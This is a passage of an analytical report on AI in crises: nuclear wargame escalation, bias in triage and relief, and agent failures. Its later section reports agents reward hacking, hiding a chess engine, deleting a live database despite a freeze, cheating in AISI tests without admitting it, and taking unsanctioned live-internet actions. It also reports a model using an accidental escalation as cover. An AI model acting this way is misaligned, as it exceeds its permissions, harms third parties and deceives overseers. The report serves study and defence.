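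All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the game. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident turned into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes this point in its title. Accidents in the game could only make an action more severe, so they inflated escalation.

### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports differ on the meaning of the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, because Payne uses it for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games (20 of the 21) in which both sides used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. At least one side did this in every game. In another passage, it is the share of games that "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets. King's College London's *King's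 study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second. Morales's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* uses only the second.

Even the second count includes more than the actual use of nuclear weapons. Payne counts a game if either side reached the step for a limited nuclear strike or any step above it, but two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and nobody used one later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 games, not 20. The count also includes actions that reached this level by accident.

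The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which the models took one or more actions as severe as a limited strike or worse. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which is easy to misread as a share of decisions. Such actions made up between 4 and 11 per cent of the roughly 650 the models took. Payne lists 28 that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more.

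Only the game GPT-5.2 played against itself stayed below this level. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond saying it was considering nuclear weapons.

### The effect of deadlines

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The other nine were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight with deadlines. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and won after choosing a limited strike.

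GPT-5.2 would have seemed the most cautious of the three models if it had been tested only in crises without deadlines. Leaders usually face deadlines, so this may be the study's most useful result for anyone choosing an AI adviser.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. But he reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds with the same story and no enforced deadline, which suggests that time pressure had some effect of its own.

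### Experiments before and since

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had earlier tested five models in simulated wargames for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The worst model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

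Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when details of the scenario changed, according to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues. Few studies in the field include a human comparison like this, but the models tested are now several generations old.

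Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's whole tournament with the newest models. Two later experiments changed important parts of the set-up and found much less escalation.

| Experiment | Role of the model | Possible actions | What the model was trying to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader facing a rival | Menu of 30 | To gain or hold territory | Limited nuclear strike or a more severe step in 20 of 21 games |
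| League and Dawson | Player for one of two nuclear powers | Free choice | Its own aims, until one side received a fixed goal | Peaceful ways out, then nuclear use once there was a fixed goal |
| Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues | Adviser | Menu of 5 | No score and no opponent | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let the models set their own agendas. The two sides avoided war, even when one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The result is striking, but it rests on only a few runs of each version.

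Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, came closest to testing models as advisers. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five responses. Depending on the model, between 8 and 22 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat. Fewer than 2 per cent recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers did. The rates also varied with the country the model was advising. The researchers did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether these rates are high.

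The answers were also unstable. The researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistent models are not necessarily safe, however, as Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

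Seemingly minor choices, such as the language a model reasons in, can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 behaved differently in an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, which suggests that newer models do not all behave the same way.

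### Do the rules of the game explain the escalation?

Critics of Payne's study say that the models were only playing to win. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post written with help from several chatbots, argues that the game offered no reward for making peace. The appendices to Payne's paper largely support this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. Both sides lost troops and weapons, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw the results of earlier turns, from which they could learn that escalation was rewarded.

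Payne answers a related complaint, that a setting taken from the Cold War had primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He notes that different models behaved very differently in the same setting, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. GPT-5.2 even held back while losing open-ended games. This shows that the rules did not fully determine the models' behaviour, but League and Dawson's experiment suggests that the models might have escalated less under rules that rewarded a settlement.

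League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the matter. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no fixed goals and no menu of actions, and they do not know which difference mattered. They propose running a single model a few hundred times to find out which did. Panda and Reddie may also be partly right that models learn to escalate from what strategists write.

Attributing the escalation to the rules is only partly reassuring, because a government could create the same conditions. Models escalated most when they had a fixed goal and a deadline, and asking a model how to win a dispute by Friday would give it both. If the goal causes the escalation, officials can reduce it by asking for ways to end the dispute with acceptable losses, which is much easier than retraining a model.

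The second complaint is that the models were not the newest. Anthropic had already replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 by the time GPT-5.2 came out. Payne expected all three models to be replaced soon, and by December 2026 they had been. His results are therefore evidence about how models can behave and what to test, but they cannot establish how a current model would behave.

A third objection is that nobody intends to put a model in charge. Payne (2026) agrees, but replies in *Shall we play a game?* that models are starting to support human strategists, so it matters how they handle deception, reputation and risk. This is a good reason to study them, but a model that launches missiles when playing a leader may not recommend launching them when advising one. As an adviser, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, although that test also lacked an opponent,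 a score and a sequence of turns. An experiment in which officials make decisions with and without a model's advice would be much more informative.

### Simulations for training and analysis

Payne also defends simulation as a research tool. Models can play thousands of games, far more than people could, which would let researchers look for situations in which deterrence fails. He adds that the results are useful only if someone has checked where the models do and do not reason like people.

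In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that simulations should map the ways a crisis could develop rather than predict which one will happen. He thinks Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real crises. In his own simulations, which include a war over Taiwan in 2030, he provides military doctrine and historical cases to a model and runs each scenario hundreds of times. In these simulations, nuclear use tends to begin when a side is about to lose a conventional war, not when the state is collapsing, and it usually remains limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but he also built lessons from such exercises into the simulations, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

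Panda and Reddie object that researchers who run games with only models as players learn about the models, not about the people who would make the decisions. League and Dawson reply that future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together, so games should include both. Matlin (2026) is stricter, arguing in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame that uses a language model should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. One of his concerns is that a model may determine both what a side attempts and what happens as a result, so that its assumptions about escalation affect both.

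The case for using models is stronger in training than in forecasting. Trainees need an opponent that surprises them and makes them explain their choices, and a model can do this without accurately imitating a foreign leader. It is also available at any hour for repeated practice. The armed forces are already experimenting, and *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports a Marine Corps tournament of people against AI. However, officers may remember how the model reacted and expect a real adversary to do the same. A debriefing can reduce this risk by showing them several runs of the same crisis that ended differently.

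### When cyber defence widens a crisis

AI can also worsen a crisis without advising anyone. An agent defending a network may disrupt systems in another country, whose government may think the disruption was deliberate. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) identifies blocking, rerouting and deception as automatic defences that could have this effect.

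Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so an agent that blocks the source of an attack may cut off a foreign hospital or power company. Rerouting traffic along other connections can slow or interrupt a neighbour's service. Deception gives an intruder false information, for example from a decoy server, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks in may report it as fact.

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in an electricity grid. An agent monitoring a substation's control network detects what look like malicious commands to the relays that protect the substation's equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks outside addresses and sets up decoys. Each step makes sense to an engineer, but grids often cross borders, so a neighbouring operator may lose a connection before anyone at either company knows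 about the attack. No person chose these actions at the time, so the company would have to reconstruct them from logs before it could explain them.

In normal times, engineers on both sides could sort this out by telephone. During a confrontation, each government may be expecting an attack, and a sudden loss of contact with part of the grid could look like the start of one. If the second country responds in kind, or its own agents start blocking traffic, it will look to the first country like retaliation for something it never decided to do.

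When accidents happened in Payne's game, the opponent likewise saw the action but did not know it was unintended. The models did not always try to clear up the misunderstanding. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one.

This danger is still mostly hypothetical. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic cyber defence as largely conceptual, and grid operators normally require human authorisation before software can change safety-critical equipment. But simpler automation can already block foreign addresses, and Britain's Cyber Shield might do so for the whole country.

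Yazdinejad and colleagues propose limits on what agents may do alone, fixed points at which a person must step in, records that others can audit, and arrangements for coordinating across borders. These measures need not make defence much slower. An agent could isolate its owner's equipment at once but ask a person before doing anything likely to affect a foreign network. In the substation, the most urgent step would remain automatic, and an engineer could warn the neighbouring operator before blocking its traffic.

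## How bias enters and grows

Some models tested in simulated crises gave different advice depending on which country they were advising. This is bias if nothing about the situation justifies the difference. In an emergency, bias can make an ambulance reach one patient later than another with the same symptoms. In network monitoring, it can lead analysts to investigate one group of staff for behaviour they would ignore in others.

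### Where bias comes from

AI systems can easily miss people who leave few records. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes a system that estimates disaster damage from sources such as social media posts and images, and warns that the system may under-represent communities that use social media less. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, the data behind medical triage systems often include too few older people, and evaluations of these systems rarely cover dialects or limited English.

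A system can also go wrong by measuring something other than need. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated these patients as lower risk than White patients who were no sicker (recounted in Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*). Ranking flooded districts by insurance claims would have the same fault, because uninsured homes produce no claims.

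Bias can also come from instruments. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* notes that sensors that measure blood oxygen through the skin read too high for people with darker skin, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. It also cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings, so staff made the device's error worse.

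A language model also has biases from its training, which may come from the text it learned from or from the later stage in which developers adjust its behaviour. These biases can affect its output even when an agency's own data are sound.

Finally, an agent's actions can add to a bias through a feedback loop. An agent that sends out crews and learns from what they log may repeat its error many times before anyone reviews the results. Biased advice can have the same effect if people always follow it, as they are prone to do, but someone who doubts it can send a crew elsewhere and find what the records missed.

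### A feedback loop between two districts

Suppose that a flood has done equal damage in two districts, North and South. North has filed 60 reports and South 40, perhaps because more phones still work in North. Each day an agent sends out 100 crews, every crew finds one damaged house, and the agent adds these findings to the reports. (All the numbers are invented.)

If the agent sends crews in proportion to the reports, 60 go to North and 40 to South. Their findings bring the totals to 120 and 80, so the split is still 60:40. The new findings are all accurate, but they don't show which district needs more help. If the agent instead sends every crew to the district with more reports, the totals become 160 and 40, and South can never catch up because no crews go there.

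The agent can correct for this by weighting each finding by how likely a crew was to look for it. When 60 per cent of crews go to North and 40 per cent to South, the weighted findings are equal:

60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

Adding them to the original reports gives 160 and 140, or about 53:47, and the split moves closer to equal each day.

| Rule for sending crews | Totals after 1 day | Totals after 10 days | North's share after 10 days |
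|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the totals | 120:80 | 660:440 | 60% |
| All to the leading district | 160:40 | 1,060:40 | 96% |
| In proportion, with weighted findings | 160:140 | 1,060:1,040 | 50.5% |

Weighting works only if both districts have some chance of a visit. When every crew goes to North, the agency has no findings from South to weight, so it would have to reserve a few crews for places that the agent ranks low.

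The example simplifies a model from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). Each day a police officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to their recorded incidents, and any crime the officer finds adds to that area's count. If the areas have equal crime, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting counts and on chance. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the first area would typically end up with 55 to 65 per cent of the visits.

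The result is much worse if the areas differ even slightly. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model eventually sends the officer to the area with the higher rate every time, although the difference would justify only a slightly uneven split.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, 57 per cent of officers should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most, but the model eventually sent them all to the first. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers then randomly discarded some of the officers' findings, dropping more from the area they visited more often. This has the same effect as weighting, and it brought the split close to the right one.

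Their correction assumes that residents' reports reflect the true level of crime. In a flood, the equivalent assumption about damage fails wherever the phones are down. But the loop is weaker in relief work than in policing, because a repaired house no longer needs a crew. An agent that subtracts finished work from each district's total will eventually send crews to South, though perhaps too late. The loop is more dangerous when past findings count as evidence of future trouble, as they do in crime statistics or a list of suspicious users.

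### Emergency triage

The best measurements of bias come from medical triage. Researchers change one detail in a patient's record, such as sex, and check whether a model's urgency rating changes. Most use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (can wait).

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases drawn from a Boston hospital's records. Changing the patient's sex and first name altered the rating in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

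Many of these changes were probably random. When the researchers removed name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should have been identical, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated them differently in 11.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 12.0 per cent before. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent, so its changes did depend on the details removed.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini 1.34 times as often. In chest pain cases, where delay can be fatal, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Two of the other models rated each less urgent about equally often, and Nemotron 3 Super rated the man less urgent slightly more often.

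DeepSeek would still have passed a common fairness check. Among patients it rated equally urgent, the shares of women and men who later needed a hospital bed differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. An agency that compared only these group results would miss a bias that paired cases reveal.

Models can favour groups that usually receive worse care. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) created 2,280 versions of the same cases, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and gave them to seven models. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where a lower rating means higher priority. White men often received the lowest priority. Lee and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models safer may have caused such preferences. The cases came from only 205 patients, so the exact gaps could differ in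 a larger sample.

Patients' income affected AI recommendations on treatment as well as urgency in a study by Omar and colleagues, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others.

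Aljohani and colleagues tested models on 352 children's cases, adding one phrase about the family or the circumstances to each record. They told the models to ignore such information, but the nine models with stable output still changed between 5 and 41 per cent of their ratings. Neither size nor medical training prevented these changes, and the two highest rates came from a medical model and the largest model tested. Part of the effect came from adding any text at all. One small model changed 19 per cent of its ratings when the phrase said the family spoke English, compared with 26 per cent when it said they needed an interpreter.

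In their results, the most stable model lowered a child's urgency in 10.5 per cent of cases when the phrase described a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5 per cent for a weekday. Crowding does not make a child less ill, so this result matters particularly for disasters, which would crowd every hospital nearby.

### Comparing models with nurses

People are biased too, so a model's bias should be compared with that of the staff it assists. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* covers about 100,000 visits to one hospital. Black and Hispanic patients, and those who preferred a language other than English, waited longer to see a doctor. After adjustment for other differences, the delays ranged from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

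Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, estimated sex bias in nurses' triage decisions. They trained a model to imitate the recorded ratings from more than 140,000 admissions in Bordeaux, then changed the patient's sex in the records. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less urgent rating. With records from an American database, the gap was 2.2 points.

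That database comes from the Boston hospital whose records Young and Matthews used, so a rough comparison is possible. For each of their models, the table gives the share of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent rating, minus the share in which the man did. These five gaps are calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| Who or what rated the patients | Gap against women, percentage points |
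|---|---|
| Nurses in Bordeaux, imitated by a model | 1.1 |
| Nurses in Boston, imitated by a model | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8 |

DeepSeek's gap is twice the nurses' and Gemini's is similar. The gaps for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance, and Nemotron's is against men. So a hospital could increase or reduce bias against women depending on which model it chose.

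The comparison has weaknesses. Young and Matthews chose cases to balance the levels of urgency, which are not balanced in ordinary hospital records. Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that they measured patterns in documents, which may differ from what nurses do at the bedside. Even the best of the five models also matched the nurses' rating in only 44.3 per cent of cases, which is a more basic problem than bias.

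A model used in a hundred hospitals also repeats the same bias in all of them. Nurses differ from one another, so a patient whom one nurse misjudges may do better with the next. But a hospital can test a model on thousands of paired cases before using it, which it cannot do with a nurse.

### Damage assessment and relief

Researchers have warned about bias in disaster relief more often than they have measured it. The developers of CrisiSense-RAG found that their system could give too much weight to reports that contradicted the other evidence, and could apply a conclusion about a region to places where it did not hold. Either error could send help to the wrong place. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) reports that even a place's name can distort an assessment.

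Bias could also enter through the choice of where drones fly. In the drone images that Manzini and colleagues analysed after two hurricanes, the model assesses only the buildings shown, so even an accurate model will miss damage in a district that no drone has visited. Emergency managers choose where to send the drones, using their agency's rules and hazard maps. Manzini and colleagues did not examine whether those choices were biased.

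There is even less evidence on how AI would distribute aid. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) proposes a way to build fairness into decisions about who gets help first after floods in Bangladesh. To test such a ranking, researchers would have to compare it with a survey of need that did not depend on who had reported damage, such as one based on visits to a random sample of homes.

### Bias in cyber defence

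The clearest evidence of bias in cyber defence concerns code quality. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. These included Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority) and Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), none of which had any bearing on the coding task.

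CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's model 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in the accompanying text and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in all, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable when the request contained no sensitive terms, compared with 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. If an agent wrote patches with such a model, some customers could end up less secure because of who or where they are.

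Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, since the 27 per cent comes from one very specific scenario. Each variation had 250 tests, so the increase amounts to about 20 more pieces of vulnerable code. The largest of more than a hundred differences is also likely to overstate the true effect. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant differences for several subjects, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The company doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

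There is less evidence about bias in flagging users or regions. The alert triage tests described earlier counted missed attacks and false alarms overall, not separately for different groups. The nearest example is the university's agent, which raised doubts about a harmless tunnelling service and so about the students who used it.

Security teams can check for a feedback loop by comparing breach rates instead of totals. Suppose analysts examine 200 contractors' accounts and find 8 breaches, then examine 50 employees' accounts and find 2. The totals make contractors look four times as risky, but the rate is 4 per cent in both groups. An agent that learned only from the list of breaches could not calculate these rates, because the list leaves out the accounts in which analysts found nothing.

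Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an attack, could plausibly suffer in a similar way, though this effect has not been measured. Companies and governments publish attributions only for attackers they watch and are willing to name. An agent that learned from these attributions might too readily blame a country they often name, and its conclusion could then become evidence in the next case. The error could go unnoticed for years, because who ordered an attack often stays secret.

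### How agents reinforce one another's errors

Several agents can protect against bias by catching one another's mistakes, but only if their errors are reasonably independent. Suppose a damage report makes it 60 per cent likely that North needs more help than South, or odds of 3 to 2. A second agent reads both the report and the first agent's conclusion and treats them as separate pieces of evidence. The odds become 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. If a third agent repeats the mistake, they become 27 to 8, or 77 per cent, although there is no new evidence. ASD's ACSC warns that bias can be amplified when developers do not understand how their agents interact.

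Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, using eight models and 70 scenarios, such as decisions about organ transplants and visas. In each scenario, agents had to divide their preference among three people of different ages, sexes and races. The researchers measured how unequal the division was, with zero meaning all three people were equally likely to be chosen.

Preferences became stronger as each agent read the reasoning of those before it. In groups of closely connected agents, the final inequality was 2.04 times the first agent's with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mix of the two. Neither mixing models nor giving agents different professions or roles solved the problem, although an agent told to criticise the others' reasoning sometimes reduced the inequality for a while. In one chain of agents, the final choices tended to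 favour younger people, women and Black people.

Outside information could also start the process. In a visa scenario, the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest candidate, and the later agents took its reasoning as confirmation.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much agents would discriminate in practice. Li and colleagues had agents compare people who differed only in personal characteristics, and told the agents to consider age, race and gender. A real dispatch agent would have medical or damage information. The study is stronger evidence that agents strengthen one another's preferences than it is of how often they would discriminate.

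In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased some agents and measured the effect on the whole group. The agents predicted which students would fail a course, and the researchers tracked how far the gap between women's and men's predicted failure rates moved. With Gemini 3, biasing each of three agents separately moved the gap by 7.7, 10.3 and 0.8 percentage points, a total of 18.8. Biasing all three at once moved it by 36.6 points.

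Biases in interacting agents had a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects in only some of the models Wu and colleagues tested, although they state this as a general conclusion. In the same test, the combined effect exceeded the sum for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 and fell short of it for the other three. The choice of model mattered more, since the combined effect for GPT-5.4 was 10.3 points, less than a third of Gemini 3's.

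They also tested a safeguard in which an ordinary statistical model made its own prediction and a judge agent stepped in only if that prediction disagreed with the predicting agent's. This reduced the effect by 74 per cent on average when only the predicting agent was biased, but helped much less when the judge was biased as well. The divided alert-triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built should also avoid counting the same evidence twice, because its second part does not receive the first part's reasoning. However, nobody has tested whether it reduces bias between groups.

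### Which corrections worked

Removing personal details is the simplest correction, and it worked well for some models. It almost eliminated Gemini's changes between the male and female versions of a case, with little loss of accuracy. Guerra-Adames and colleagues closed the gap between women and men by retraining their model on records without any indication of the patient's sex. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when name, age and sex were removed, but was 1.25 in a follow-up test that kept the patient's age. But Nemotron's agreement with the nurses fell by about half.

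Some of these details are also medically useful. Women having a heart attack may report tiredness, nausea or jaw pain instead of the symptoms more typical of men, so a model without data on a patient's sex may miss the heart attack. The aim should be to stop a model from using such details where they are irrelevant, which is harder than deleting them.

Training on local cases did better in the test by Aljohani and colleagues. After this training, a small model changed 5.3 per cent of its ratings in response to added phrases, down from 16.0 per cent, and it still responded when the researchers added serious symptoms. However, nurses had rated most of the training cases, so the model could have learned their biases while becoming less sensitive to added phrases.

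Telling a model to be fair had mixed results in tests by Young and Matthews. It cut Gemini's gap against women from 1.7 to 0.6 points with no loss of accuracy, but it turned GPT-4.1 Nano's small gap against women into a 4.2-point gap against men.

Studies disagree about whether asking models to reason step by step reduces bias. Lee and colleagues found that it did, whereas Young and Matthews found that it made four of their five models change more ratings. DeepSeek's gap against women roughly doubled, to 8.6 points, so the changes were not just random variation. The two studies used different models and instructions, so a hospital cannot assume that either result applies to its own system.

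Manzini and colleagues regard human oversight as the only practical safeguard against unequal treatment in the near term. But a person who reviews one rating at a time will rarely notice bias, because each rating may look reasonable by itself. Reviewers also need the results of paired tests, repeated whenever the supplier changes the model.

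## How agents fail when nobody is attacking them

An agent can do harm even when its data are fair and nobody is trying to mislead it. It may meet the wording of its goal but defeat the purpose, go beyond its task, or guess at a fact it could have checked. Errors can build up over a long task, and one agent's error can spread to other agents. Incidents often combine several of these failures.

### Following the letter of a goal

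A goal is a short description of something more complicated that its author wants, so an agent can meet the goal without doing what the author wanted. For example, an agent might skip security updates to keep a server running. Similarly, if an ambulance service tells a dispatch agent to minimise the average response time, the agent can do this by sending crews to nearby calls first, while a patient on a remote farm waits and may die.

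Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when an agent takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the job. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

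Agents can fail because their goals are vague. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess as a test of "your ability". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess program to choose its moves without disclosing this. Hoang then defined the phrase as what the model could work out for itself, and the model did not use the program in any of five attempts. The original wording arguably allowed the program, although that does not excuse hiding its use. An ambulance service could similarly clarify its agent's goal by adding a maximum wait for every patient, but it will not think of every such condition before a disaster.

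### Exceeding the scope of a task

Owners also limit how an agent may reach its goal, for example by naming the systems it may access. An agent assigned to check one laptop for an infection exceeds its scope if it starts disabling accounts across the company, even if the infection is real.

AISI has measured how often models cheat in its cyber tests, where they have to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. It counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. In results from July 2026, all five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss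 cases and the models did not always admit to cheating when asked.

An agent can also exceed its permissions during ordinary work. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access, so it worked only if the agent complied. When questioned, the agent admitted acting without permission. This admission is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

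### The AISI incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their scope occurred during an AISI evaluation that compared a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber security challenge on the two networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

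| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the 19 actions were not independent. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some runs influenced later ones.

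The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. No agent broke out of the test environment.

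On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. However, the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It credits much of this to alert people and ordinary security practice, and says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

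Other developers disclosed similar incidents that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases in which models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. One of Anthropic's cases went undetected for months.

Experts disagree about what to conclude. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises human choices, saying in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, thinks the problem is harder to fix, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. AISI's results are compatible with both views. Five of the seven models did not behave this way under the same permissive conditions, but 44 runs across those five models are too few to show that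 they never would.

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, points out that the summer's incidents began in different ways, but nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. The lack of monitoring is the most useful point for defenders, because they can start monitoring agents well before anyone knows how to train them never to overstep. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, restrict internet access more tightly and check that each task can be solved as intended.

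### Guessing when information is missing

An agent that lacks a fact often makes a plausible guess when it could look the fact up, ask someone or stop. The weather assistant and the alert-triage agents described earlier both did this. Such guesses do more damage when the agent can act on them.

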